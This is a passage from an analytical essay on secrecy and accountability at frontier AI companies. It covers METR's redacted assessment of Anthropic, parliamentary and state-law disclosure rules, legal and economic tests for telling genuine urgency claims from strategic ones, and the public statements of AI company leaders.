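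In the Pentagon Papers case, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three. In June 1971 the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* began publishing the secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them. Erwin Griswold, the solicitor general, had very little time to prepare the government's argument for the Supreme Court, so he asked officials which parts were really dangerous and gave the judges a sealed list of 11 items.

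Griswold later doubted his own case. In a 1989 *Washington Post* article, he wrote that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from the publication. He thought officials classified far too much, mostly to avoid embarrassment, though he accepted that secrecy could be necessary for a short time, such as during negotiations. His judgement has some weight because he had seen the government's list and had good reason to defend the case he made. But the lack of harm is partly due to Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the papers but kept back the volumes on diplomatic negotiations, which especially worried officials.

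These two cases cannot show how often claims of dangerous secrets are false. Governments are more willing to release harmless documents than harmful ones, so the secrets that come out are not a fair sample. The cases do suggest that a judge or another outsider should read the disputed material before accepting a description of it.

### Keeping a secret in public

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed a rule for such cases in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He began with the dilemma that citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about, but some policies that citizens would support cannot work in the open. If the police announced which cars they were using to follow a suspect, for example, the suspect would escape.

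Thompson's solution was to let a government conceal the details of a policy if citizens and their representatives can openly discuss whether to conceal them. In his terms, first-order secrecy requires second-order publicity. Officials cannot simply assume that the public would agree if it knew. In the police example, a legislature can debate when officers may use unmarked cars without learning where the cars are.

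The rule excludes secrets whose existence is also secret, such as the U-2 during the missile gap scare, because people can't question a decision they have never heard of.

*Reynolds* exposes a weakness in Thompson's rule. The Air Force claimed secrecy openly, and lawyers argued about the claim up to the Supreme Court. But they were arguing about the Air Force's own description of a document that no judge had read. Public debate about a secret depends on an accurate description of it, so someone independent needs to check the description.

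Thompson was writing about governments, and the law lets companies keep trade secrets without asking voters. But Thompson's rule fits frontier developers better than it fits most businesses, because these developers ask the public to accept serious risks based on evidence they control. Anthropic also says it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

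In 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that improves AI could leave less time to deal with every other danger. METR's staff saw data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate was rough, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

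According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from getting still faster. He also points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace, which the internal models make hard to believe.

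The hidden evidence seems to support Anthropic's catastrophe claim, so Anthropic is unlikely to have redacted it to protect an exaggerated warning. The U-2's secret photographs, by contrast, undermined the claim of a missile gap. But readers have only METR's word that the unpublished evidence is stronger than the published evidence. METR also reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together.

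Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this kind of reliance in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims an auditor could simply check. Financial auditors can apply known rules to private accounts, but AI evaluators are still working out what the rules should be, and other researchers cannot criticise or improve reasoning they are not allowed to read.

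METR's assessment meets much of Thompson's rule. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. People could therefore argue about whether Anthropic had removed too much, as members of the British Parliament soon did.

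### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Outside access also uncovered a problem with a claim Anthropic had already published. In its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

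METR used numbers in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the measures Anthropic watches for early signs of acceleration. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

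Anthropic's sentence was defensible, since its best estimate was below two. It was also the most reassuring way to describe that estimate, and the doubts were in the version the public could not read. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead, and the company let METR publish the criticism.

Anthropic then changed its public position. At the start of November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's work may have influenced that decision, though the dates alone are weak evidence.

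### The request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's full report. He wanted either the complete text or an explanation of each redaction within a week, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026), who runs the company's business in Britain and Ireland, gave the same reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

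Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said Anthropic could still show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's second request is a good test of Anthropic's reason for secrecy. A committee of politicians does not train AI models, so the information could accelerate a competitor only if somebody leaked it. Because a leak is possible, Anthropic might fairly ask for a secure reading room or a smaller group of readers. If it refused every such arrangement, commercial secrecy would be a less convincing explanation. Unlike METR, which can publish a critical finding but cannot make Anthropic answer questions, a committee can call witnesses and recommend a law.

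American legislators have stronger tools for getting information. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but he also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

Anthropic has shown METR unpublished material for some time. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it supplied both a redacted and a complete draft of the risk report. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The next month, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms.

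| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | What the company could do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, published 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, published 5 November 2026 | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redact any non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |
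| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, announced 15 October 2026 | Internal tools and systems, much as employees do | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced in November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

The most important improvement is that Anthropic no longer has a veto. Under the older terms, it could have blocked an unwelcome review, but it did not use that power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions during Anthropic's own review. But readers see only the reviews that a company chose not to veto, so they can learn little from published reviews about what a veto might have suppressed.

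OpenAI's power to redact "confidential" information could be very broad, because almost everything inside a company is confidential. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the finding concerns a model the company is about to release. Anthropic's terms for METR look better as written, but its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. A company that wanted a favourable verdict could rely on whichever evaluator had the weakest terms.

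The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Jurkovic and colleagues had nothing removed, but they had read only one internal document. The November assessment lost most of its best evidence to redaction because METR had seen so much more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, lost no important information except where noted. If the public judged companies by how much they redacted, companies would be safest showing evaluators very little.

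Voluntary access also lets a company choose its examiner. Ruberry reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). Three months later, White wrote to Parliament praising the company's continuing work with Britain's AI Security Institute.

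### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported the two sides' differing explanations in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

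OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

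Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the researchers told METR, what the rules allowed and whether OpenAI had punished similar breaches before. OpenAI holds much of that evidence, including the results of its investigation. The company cited confidentiality rather than the danger of AI, so this was not an urgency claim. The case still raises the same difficulty as *Reynolds*. An independent person could read the investigation in private and report whether it supported the company's explanation.

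California law might not have protected the researchers even if their concerns were serious. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

### The government's unpublished framework

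Axios reported in 2026 that the White House was withholding its framework for evaluating advanced AI models. Thompson's rule applies directly here, because a government is keeping the secret.

Officials have a good reason to hide test questions, because developers could train a model to pass them and some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish. They have a less obvious reason to hide which models the government tests, what results would concern officials, and who decides how to respond. Those are ordinary rules of public administration. If companies know them and voters do not, the secrecy mainly excludes people who might object that the rules are too weak or that officials apply them unfairly.

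### What state law requires

SB 53 has a redaction rule that resembles Thompson's. A developer may remove material from a document the law requires it to publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the complete version for five years, so an investigator could later check the explanation.

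This limit is fairly weak because it allows redactions to protect trade secrets. A developer can remove something that would only help a competitor without arguing that publishing it would endanger anyone, and no official has to approve the redaction first. The rule also applies only to documents that developers publish to comply with the law. METR wrote its assessment voluntarily, so its redactions depended on its agreement with Anthropic.

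The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also let developers publish redacted safety plans, but state officials could ask for a copy with almost nothing removed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, the final act lets developers redact published documents and explain why. The original version was better on this point, since officials could have checked a redaction without making the secret public.

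### A ladder of partial disclosure

A dispute about secrecy can end at any of three steps between silence and full publication. Each step gives the public more than the one before.

The first is sealed review, in which an independent reviewer reads everything and reports whether the hidden evidence supports the public claim. The trial judge in *Reynolds* proposed this, and METR has done it several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a complete copy of the report, including passages missing from the public version.

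The reviewer should also judge whether the redactions are necessary, which does not always happen. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined a February 2026 report, METR noted the report's substantial reliance on non-public evidence but did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. A second reviewer would help too, since METR and Anthropic both found the evidence in the November assessment hard to interpret.

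The next step is to publish a reason for each redaction. In its letter to Parliament, Anthropic gave one reason for everything it withheld. Separate reasons would let readers distinguish a passage that could help someone build a weapon from one that would reduce Anthropic's lead. They would also make dishonesty riskier, because a reviewer who had read the passage could contradict a specific reason more easily than a general one. Some explanations would have to be vague, as METR found, but a company could usually still say whether it was protecting the public or its business.

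The last step is to release the material after a fixed delay. The US Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, when they can no longer move markets. Details of AI training lose their value much sooner. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, so a one-year delay might be enough for many of these details. Instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous, so a company could keep them secret indefinitely.

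Fast progress makes a delay in releasing evidence easier to accept, but it also makes the evidence less useful by the time it is released. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of compounding acceleration at Anthropic would lead to superintelligence within a year. If that were even roughly right, evidence released after a year would come too late to affect the most important decisions. The more urgent a company says the danger is, the stronger the case for letting reviewers chosen by a legislature see the evidence immediately, under seal.

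When the company redacts information, it should set a date for releasing it, and someone else should decide whether to postpone that date. Otherwise the people the release would embarrass can keep delaying it, as senior NSA officials did with Hanyok's study of the Gulf of Tonkin.

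## How can a genuine urgency claim be told from a strategic one?

An urgency claim is genuine if the speaker asks for an exemption because of the danger, and strategic if the speaker mainly wants the exemption for another reason. Nobody can observe that motive directly. A reviewer who reads a company's sealed evidence can judge whether a danger is real, but not why the company is talking about it. Judges face the same difficulty when someone accuses a government of hiding its real reasons, and economists have worked out when to believe a person who gains from being believed.

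### How courts find a pretext

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp* (1977) lists the evidence that judges may use to infer a hidden purpose behind an official decision. A nonprofit company had sued Arlington Heights, a nearly all-white suburb of Chicago, for racial discrimination after the village refused to rezone land for low- and moderate-income housing. Judges can look at whom a decision hurts, its historical background, the events that led up to it, any departure from normal procedure or from the usual criteria, and what officials said at the time. If the village had suddenly changed the zoning on hearing of the company's plans, for example, the justices would have thought it "a far different case".

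The village won. It had reserved the area for single-family houses since 1959, it had followed its usual procedure, and its planning commission had scheduled two extra hearings. Although the refusal arguably fell harder on minorities, who made up 18 per cent of the Chicago area's population but 40 per cent of the income groups eligible for the homes, the justices did not consider that enough to rule against the village.

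Most of these factors apply easily to AI, but a departure from normal procedure is harder to interpret. Everyone who claims urgency asks for one, so the request alone does little to distinguish genuine claims from strategic ones. It becomes suspicious when the speaker also wants to skip steps for which there is plenty of time, such as explaining the decision afterwards.

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the US secretary of commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But more than 12,000 pages of internal papers, which the government agreed to add to the court record, showed that Ross had started working toward the question about a week after taking office, with no sign of interest in the Voting Rights Act. His director of policy did not know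 why he wanted it, but set out to "find the best rationale" and tried homeland security and immigration officials first. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers became interested only after Ross had contacted the attorney general. The department then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census "seems to have been contrived", and they sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. But the court also found that the decision itself was reasonable and supported by the evidence. Similarly, a danger can be real even when the person citing it has another motive.

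The European case began in May 2013, when Georgian investigators arrested Ivane Merabishvili, a former prime minister, on charges that included buying votes. A court detained him because he might flee or pressure witnesses. One night in December, officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about another politician's death and a former president's bank accounts, and offered to release him in return.

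The European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments to use a permitted restriction for a purpose that the convention does not allow. In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that when a government has several purposes, the predominant one determines whether it has broken this rule. Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about the court, described this as an entirely new standard. The court found a violation by nine votes to eight, because Merabishvili's detention had begun mainly as part of a criminal investigation but its main purpose later became to extract information from him.

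The judges rejected Merabishvili's other accusation, that the government had mainly wanted him out of politics. His party and the new government were bitter rivals and the timing looked suspicious, but the court that detained him had released his co-accused, a political ally, on bail. Critics who infer a company's motives from an upcoming election or share sale often have no more evidence than he did.

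### Mixed motives

The answer differs across the three cases when a speaker has both a good reason and a bad one. Suppose a company hides a training method both because attackers could use it and because rivals would copy it, and that only the first reason is proper.

- Under *Arlington Heights*, once a challenger shows that the improper reason played a part, the company must show that it would have made the same decision without it.
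- Under *Department of Commerce*, unstated reasons do no harm if the stated one is genuine. The company passes as long as fear of attackers really contributed.
- Under *Merabishvili*, the company fails if beating its rivals was the main purpose.

The *Arlington Heights* test is the most useful for AI, because outsiders can at least estimate what someone with the same fears but no commercial stake would have asked for. It is much harder to tell which of two motives was stronger, as the predominant-purpose test requires. Three of the nine judges in the *Merabishvili* majority refused to adopt that test.

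Some lawyers think judges should not look for hidden motives. Justice Clarence Thomas, who dissented on this point in the census case, warned that political opponents can easily "generate controversy with accusations of pretext". *End Arlington Heights* (Fraley, 2026) argues that judges cannot make the 1977 test work. Fraley's example is a federal appeals court that upheld a school board's admissions policy despite what he considers extensive evidence of a racial motive.

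These objections are strongest when a judge might overturn a law. A legislator deciding how far to trust a company can act on weaker evidence and revise the judgement later. But Thomas's warning still applies, especially because critics of AI companies rarely have 12,000 pages of internal papers as evidence.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from such a message when the sender and listener want different things.

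Suppose a company knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while a regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants its response to match the danger, but the company wants a response 10 points stronger. Exact numbers from the company would be useless, because the company would add 10, the regulator would subtract 10, and the company would then add more.

The company can credibly tell the regulator only whether the danger is below or above 30. The regulator responds with 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the company would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so it gains nothing by lying. If the company wanted a response at least 25 points too strong, the regulator could learn nothing from what it says. The regulator can learn more when the two sides' interests are closer.

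A vague warning is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Listeners who know about a speaker's conflict of interest may not believe a more precise warning, even if the speaker is honest. To make a precise warning credible, the speaker needs to offer evidence that others can check or do something that an insincere speaker would avoid.

The economist Michael Spence explained how such acts work in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), a study of hiring. In his model, some workers produce goods worth 1 and others goods worth 2, but an employer cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the weaker workers 1 and the stronger ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying is worth an extra 1.

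If the employer requires 1.5 units of education, the weaker workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get it. The stronger workers would spend only 0.75 for the same gain, so they do. Everyone would meet a requirement of 0.5 units, and nobody would meet one of 2.5. Education separates the two groups only if the requirement is between 1 and 2 units.

An expensive act is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere speaker would lose more by it than a sincere one. A grant for safety research costs every company the same, so a rich company can buy goodwill with it whatever it believes. Delaying a new model reduces any company's revenue, but a company that thinks the model might cause a disaster also avoids that disaster, so it loses less overall than a company that privately considers the model harmless.

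Environmental promises raise the same problem. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) contrasts refitting a factory, which costs money the company cannot recover, with publishing a net-zero pledge, which costs almost nothing however much the company later pollutes.

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies the idea to AI. CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and security. In its definition, a costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price after backing down. CSET describes four kinds:

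- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a commitment to test models.
- Sunk costs are ones the sender pays at the start, for example by building test facilities.
- Instalment costs come later and keep coming, as with continuing checks on AI systems or on how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back. Investment in AI models that people can interpret more easily is an example.

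In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested these mechanisms in experiments. All four could make a sender more credible when costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when costs were low. However, an audience can find a sender credible even when the sender is lying.

A costly signal can also fail if the prize is big enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could keep its promises until it had the technology and then break them, because the gain might far exceed the embarrassment. The paper adds that intentions change when new people take office or when people gain access to power they had never expected. It is about states, but a company that expects AI to be worth trillions of dollars could also behave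 well for years before breaking its promises.

### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' theorem can combine several pieces of evidence. For each piece, the reader divides the chance of seeing it if the claim is genuine by the chance of seeing it if the claim is strategic, then multiplies the current odds that the claim is genuine by the result. Spence similarly described employers as revising their estimates of workers with each new hire.

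The numbers in this table are invented. The listener starts at even odds that a company's urgency claim is genuine, then learns three things about the company.

| What the company does | Chance if genuine | Chance if strategic | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the claim is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| Makes a general call for regulation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 57% |
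| Supports a specific bill that binds it | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 84% |
| Asks for more secrecy than the danger needs | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 73% |

The general call is weak evidence that a company's urgency is genuine, because a strategic company would probably make it too. Supporting the bill is much stronger evidence. A genuine company is less likely to support the bill than to make the general call, but a strategic company would rarely support it at all.

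The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. A sceptic who began at 20 per cent would end at 40 per cent after the same three facts, and someone who began at 80 per cent would end at 91 per cent. Two reasonable people can therefore agree on how much weight each fact deserves and still disagree about the company.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, meaning that if the explanation is true, learning one fact does not change the probability of another. That is doubtful here. If every company that supports a binding bill also makes general calls for regulation, the call adds nothing once the listener knows about the bill. Leaving it out lowers the final figure from 73 to 67 per cent. The error grows quickly as more related evidence is added. For example, a listener may count ten speeches from one publicity campaign as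 ten pieces of evidence when they should count as one.

A larger problem is that the table includes only two kinds of company. A third, self-serving kind might sincerely fear AI but have persuaded itself that the best remedy is also the most profitable one. Suppose each kind has a starting probability of one third, and a self-serving company would make the general call with probability 0.8, support the bill with probability 0.4 and ask for the extra secrecy with probability 0.6.

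With three explanations instead of two, the same three facts give a 37 per cent chance that the company is genuine, 14 per cent that it is strategic and 49 per cent that it is sincere but self-serving. The listener should be fairly confident that the company is not lying, but suspect that self-interest has shaped its proposals. The calculation with two explanations was misleading because evidence of sincerity also counted as evidence of good judgement.

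Nobody knows the real probabilities for any AI company, so the calculation cannot show whether a company's urgency claim is genuine. It is useful mainly because a critic who uses it has to say what a sincere company would have done instead. The seven tests below are based on evidence that a genuine speaker and a strategic one would produce at different rates.

### 1. Does the remedy fit the threat?

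A sincere speaker should want whatever reduces the danger and no more exemption than that requires. The Justice Department's behaviour in the census case suggests testing this by offering a narrower remedy and seeing whether the speaker considers it. For example, someone who fears that publishing a security flaw would help attackers should be willing to brief a regulator in private. Interest in such alternatives counts in the speaker's favour. The claim is more suspect if the speaker wanted the remedy before the threat appeared, or asks for one that covers unrelated things, as the moratorium on state AI laws covered hiring software.

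A clever strategist starts with the remedy and looks for a threat to match. Ross's staff did this clumsily, and they might not have been caught if they had chosen a better reason and left fewer written records. Sincere people can also look strategic, because people who have long favoured a policy tend to notice dangers that support it. An engineer who has wanted stricter building rules for years will ask for them again after an earthquake, and may well be right.

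### 2. Does it bind the speaker?

A company's support for a rule is better evidence that its urgency is genuine when the rule would change the company's own conduct. A law mandating safety plans requires nothing new of a company that already publishes them, however strict the law looks. Support is stronger evidence if the company would have to give up revenue or speed, and would still have to do so if it fell behind. Support for a rule that burdens only competitors is evidence that the claim is strategic.

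This was the strongest evidence in the invented example, so companies also have the most to gain by faking it. A company can endorse a strict bill that it expects to fail, or praise a bill in public while its lobbyists fight the most important clauses. It might also accept a real cost because its rivals would suffer more.

A professor who warns about AI can't pass this test because they have no models for a rule to restrict. A sincere company may also fail it. If it believes it is the most careful developer, it might think the world would be safer with lighter rules for itself, which is also what a cynic would expect it to say.

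### 3. Can an outsider check the evidence?

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it, because others can verify it. In those situations, silence is suspicious because a speaker with good evidence would normally show it.

The European Court of Human Rights reasons similarly when only the government has the evidence. If the government doesn't produce it and has no good explanation, the judges may draw their own conclusions. In Merabishvili's case, prison cameras could have shown whether he had left his cell. The government said the camera system deleted its recordings after 24 hours, but the deputy minister who had reformed the system said it kept them for a month. Investigators could still get footage from ordinary traffic cameras 20 days after the event.

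An urgency claim is more credible if the speaker shows the evidence to a qualified outsider who is free to disagree, and less credible if the speaker refuses every reviewer. But someone using urgency strategically can pass this test with evidence that supports only part of the claim. Evidence that a model is good at hacking, for example, supports the claimed threat but not the deadline or the exemption from accountability. The length of a disclosure is also a poor guide. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, when it withheld Mythos Preview. Readers without access to the model could not repeat the tests.

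Sincere speakers sometimes fail to give outsiders evidence they can check. Sharing the evidence may be dangerous, or the warning may be about a system that does not exist yet, in which case the speakers can offer an argument to examine but no measurements.

### 4. Does the exemption expire?

The best sign that an urgency claim is genuine is a fixed end date, after which the speaker must argue for the exemption again with fresh evidence. An end point that the speaker controls is a much weaker sign, as the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution showed. *Merabishvili* shows why a fixed end date is needed even when the original claim was honest. The first months of detention in that case had a proper purpose, but the court required that purpose to remain the main one for as long as the detention lasted.

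However, a company can benefit from an exemption before it ends. Two years without state regulation might be enough for it to sign up most of the customers in a new market, and it could then let the exemption lapse and claim to be acting on principle. Or it may expect a busy legislature to renew the exemption without looking closely.

Some dangers, such as instructions for making a pathogen, do not expire, so a sincere speaker may have good reason to ask for a permanent measure. A measure that frees the speaker from scrutiny should normally have an end date, but a company might benefit from an end date on a safety duty that binds it.

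### 5. Is the message the same to investors, legislators and the public?

In *Arlington Heights*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave weight to what officials had said at the time, including in minutes and reports. A similar test for AI companies is to compare what they tell different audiences. If a company tells legislators that AI may be out of control within two years, its forecasts to investors should make some allowance for that. The claim is more likely to be genuine if the dates and probabilities match, and less likely if the company leaves out the danger when it addresses investors.

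A company can pass this test by giving everybody the same script. Investor documents are especially easy to misread, because lawyers will include alarming risks that no executive believes in. Internal messages are better evidence, though people write those carefully too once they expect a lawsuit.

Honest speakers also vary what they say. Investors ask about sales and legislators ask about public safety, so a difference in emphasis is weak evidence that a claim is strategic. Two executives at one company may also disagree. The test should therefore be whether the same person, at about the same time, made statements that cannot both be true.

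### 6. Does conduct change when circumstances do?

Someone moved by a danger should accept greater sacrifices when the danger grows and stop asking for an exemption when it passes. The Manhattan Project failed this test when it continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb. The judges in *Merabishvili* also noticed that the reasons for detaining Merabishvili had faded while he was still being held.

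A genuine urgency claim is easiest to tell from a strategic one if the speaker has said in advance what would change their mind, for example by naming a test result that would stop a training run. Keeping that promise when doing so is against the speaker's interests is strong evidence that the claim is genuine. Without an advance statement, a company can present any convenient delay as caution. For example, it might announce a pause in training when the chips it needs are late anyway.

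A sincere company may fail to change because its staff cannot agree on whether the situation has changed, or because large organisations are slow to act. It may also keep going despite a danger it fears because it believes its rivals would overtake it if it stopped, and from outside this looks just like indifference.

### 7. Were past predictions dated and kept?

A speaker who has given dates, left them on the record, publicly admitted the misses and explained each change deserves more trust than one whose deadline is always two years away. Promises should also be checked against what was done. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turns companies' pledges into specific indicators and scores their public behaviour against them.

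Some promises are hard for outsiders to score. The companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, and the indicator for this promise requires a company to empower an explicitly mentioned team. An outsider can easily see that a team exists but may not be able to tell how much authority it has, so a company could seem to keep this promise without keeping it. People who claim urgency strategically can also make their forecasting record look better than it is by making many predictions, or very safe ones, and publicizing those that come true. Even someone whose predictions all come true may cite one for a dishonest purpose.

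Honest people also make bad predictions, as the CIA's missile estimators did. A successful warning can look like a bad prediction too. If companies repair their software because someone predicted a wave of cyberattacks, and no wave arrives, the prediction may have been wrong or the repairs may have prevented the attacks.

### Reading the results together

The pattern of the seven results is more informative than their total, because some of the tests overlap. A company that shares little evidence will tend to do badly on both the third and seventh tests, and counting both at full weight would repeat the mistake of treating related results as independent.

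A liar is most likely to fail the fifth and sixth tests, which require telling everyone the same story for years and acting on it even when that is against their interests. A sincere but self-serving speaker can easily pass both because they believe what they are saying. They are more likely to fail the first two, by proposing a remedy that goes beyond the danger or happens to burden everyone but themselves. Passing the tests of consistency but failing those of the remedy suggests motivated reasoning more than pretext. The right response is then to rewrite the proposal rather than call the speaker a liar.

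Publishing tests like these also makes them easier to pass. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how AI companies show good intentions, how easily they could fake a signal, and how its meaning might change once they have an incentive to send it. If legislators rewarded companies for admitting outside evaluators, for example, every company would admit some, and the useful evidence would then be how much those evaluators could see.

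Old evidence is harder to manipulate. Spence distinguished signals, which people can choose to send, from "indices", which they cannot alter. A record from before the speaker had anything to gain, such as Amodei's 2013 arguments about AI risk, is close to an index.

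## Do AI developers act as if they believed their own warnings?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all train frontier models, but they have not all issued the same warnings. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Elon Musk, who founded xAI (now part of his rocket company SpaceX), had been warning about AI for years before that. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has mostly made claims about an AI race, and his former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly ridiculed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. Meta has no such warning to contradict, but it is a useful comparison because its conduct gives some idea of what a company does when it is not very worried.

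Sceptics can ask the same questions about all five developers. Do their leaders tell everyone the same story? Do they support rules that would restrict them? Do they keep their promises? Have they given anything up? Did they believe in the danger before that belief was useful to them?

### What Altman and Amodei told different audiences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety standards. Eight days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, a remark he soon withdrew. In June *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften the Act, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The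 high-risk label would have brought much stricter duties.

OpenAI's lobbying paper and Altman's testimony conflict less than they seem to. The paper dated from September 2022, eight months before the testimony, and discussed GPT-3, which was far weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. OpenAI also told *Time* that it supported separate duties for the large models that other products are built on.

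Altman's testimony of May 2025 is harder to explain. At Ted Cruz's hearing on winning the AI race, he told senators that it would be "disastrous" for America's lead if developers needed government approval before releasing powerful models. AI had become much more capable since 2023, so the danger he had described then should have grown, yet he was asking for less regulation. But the politics had changed. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Cruz wanted light regulation.

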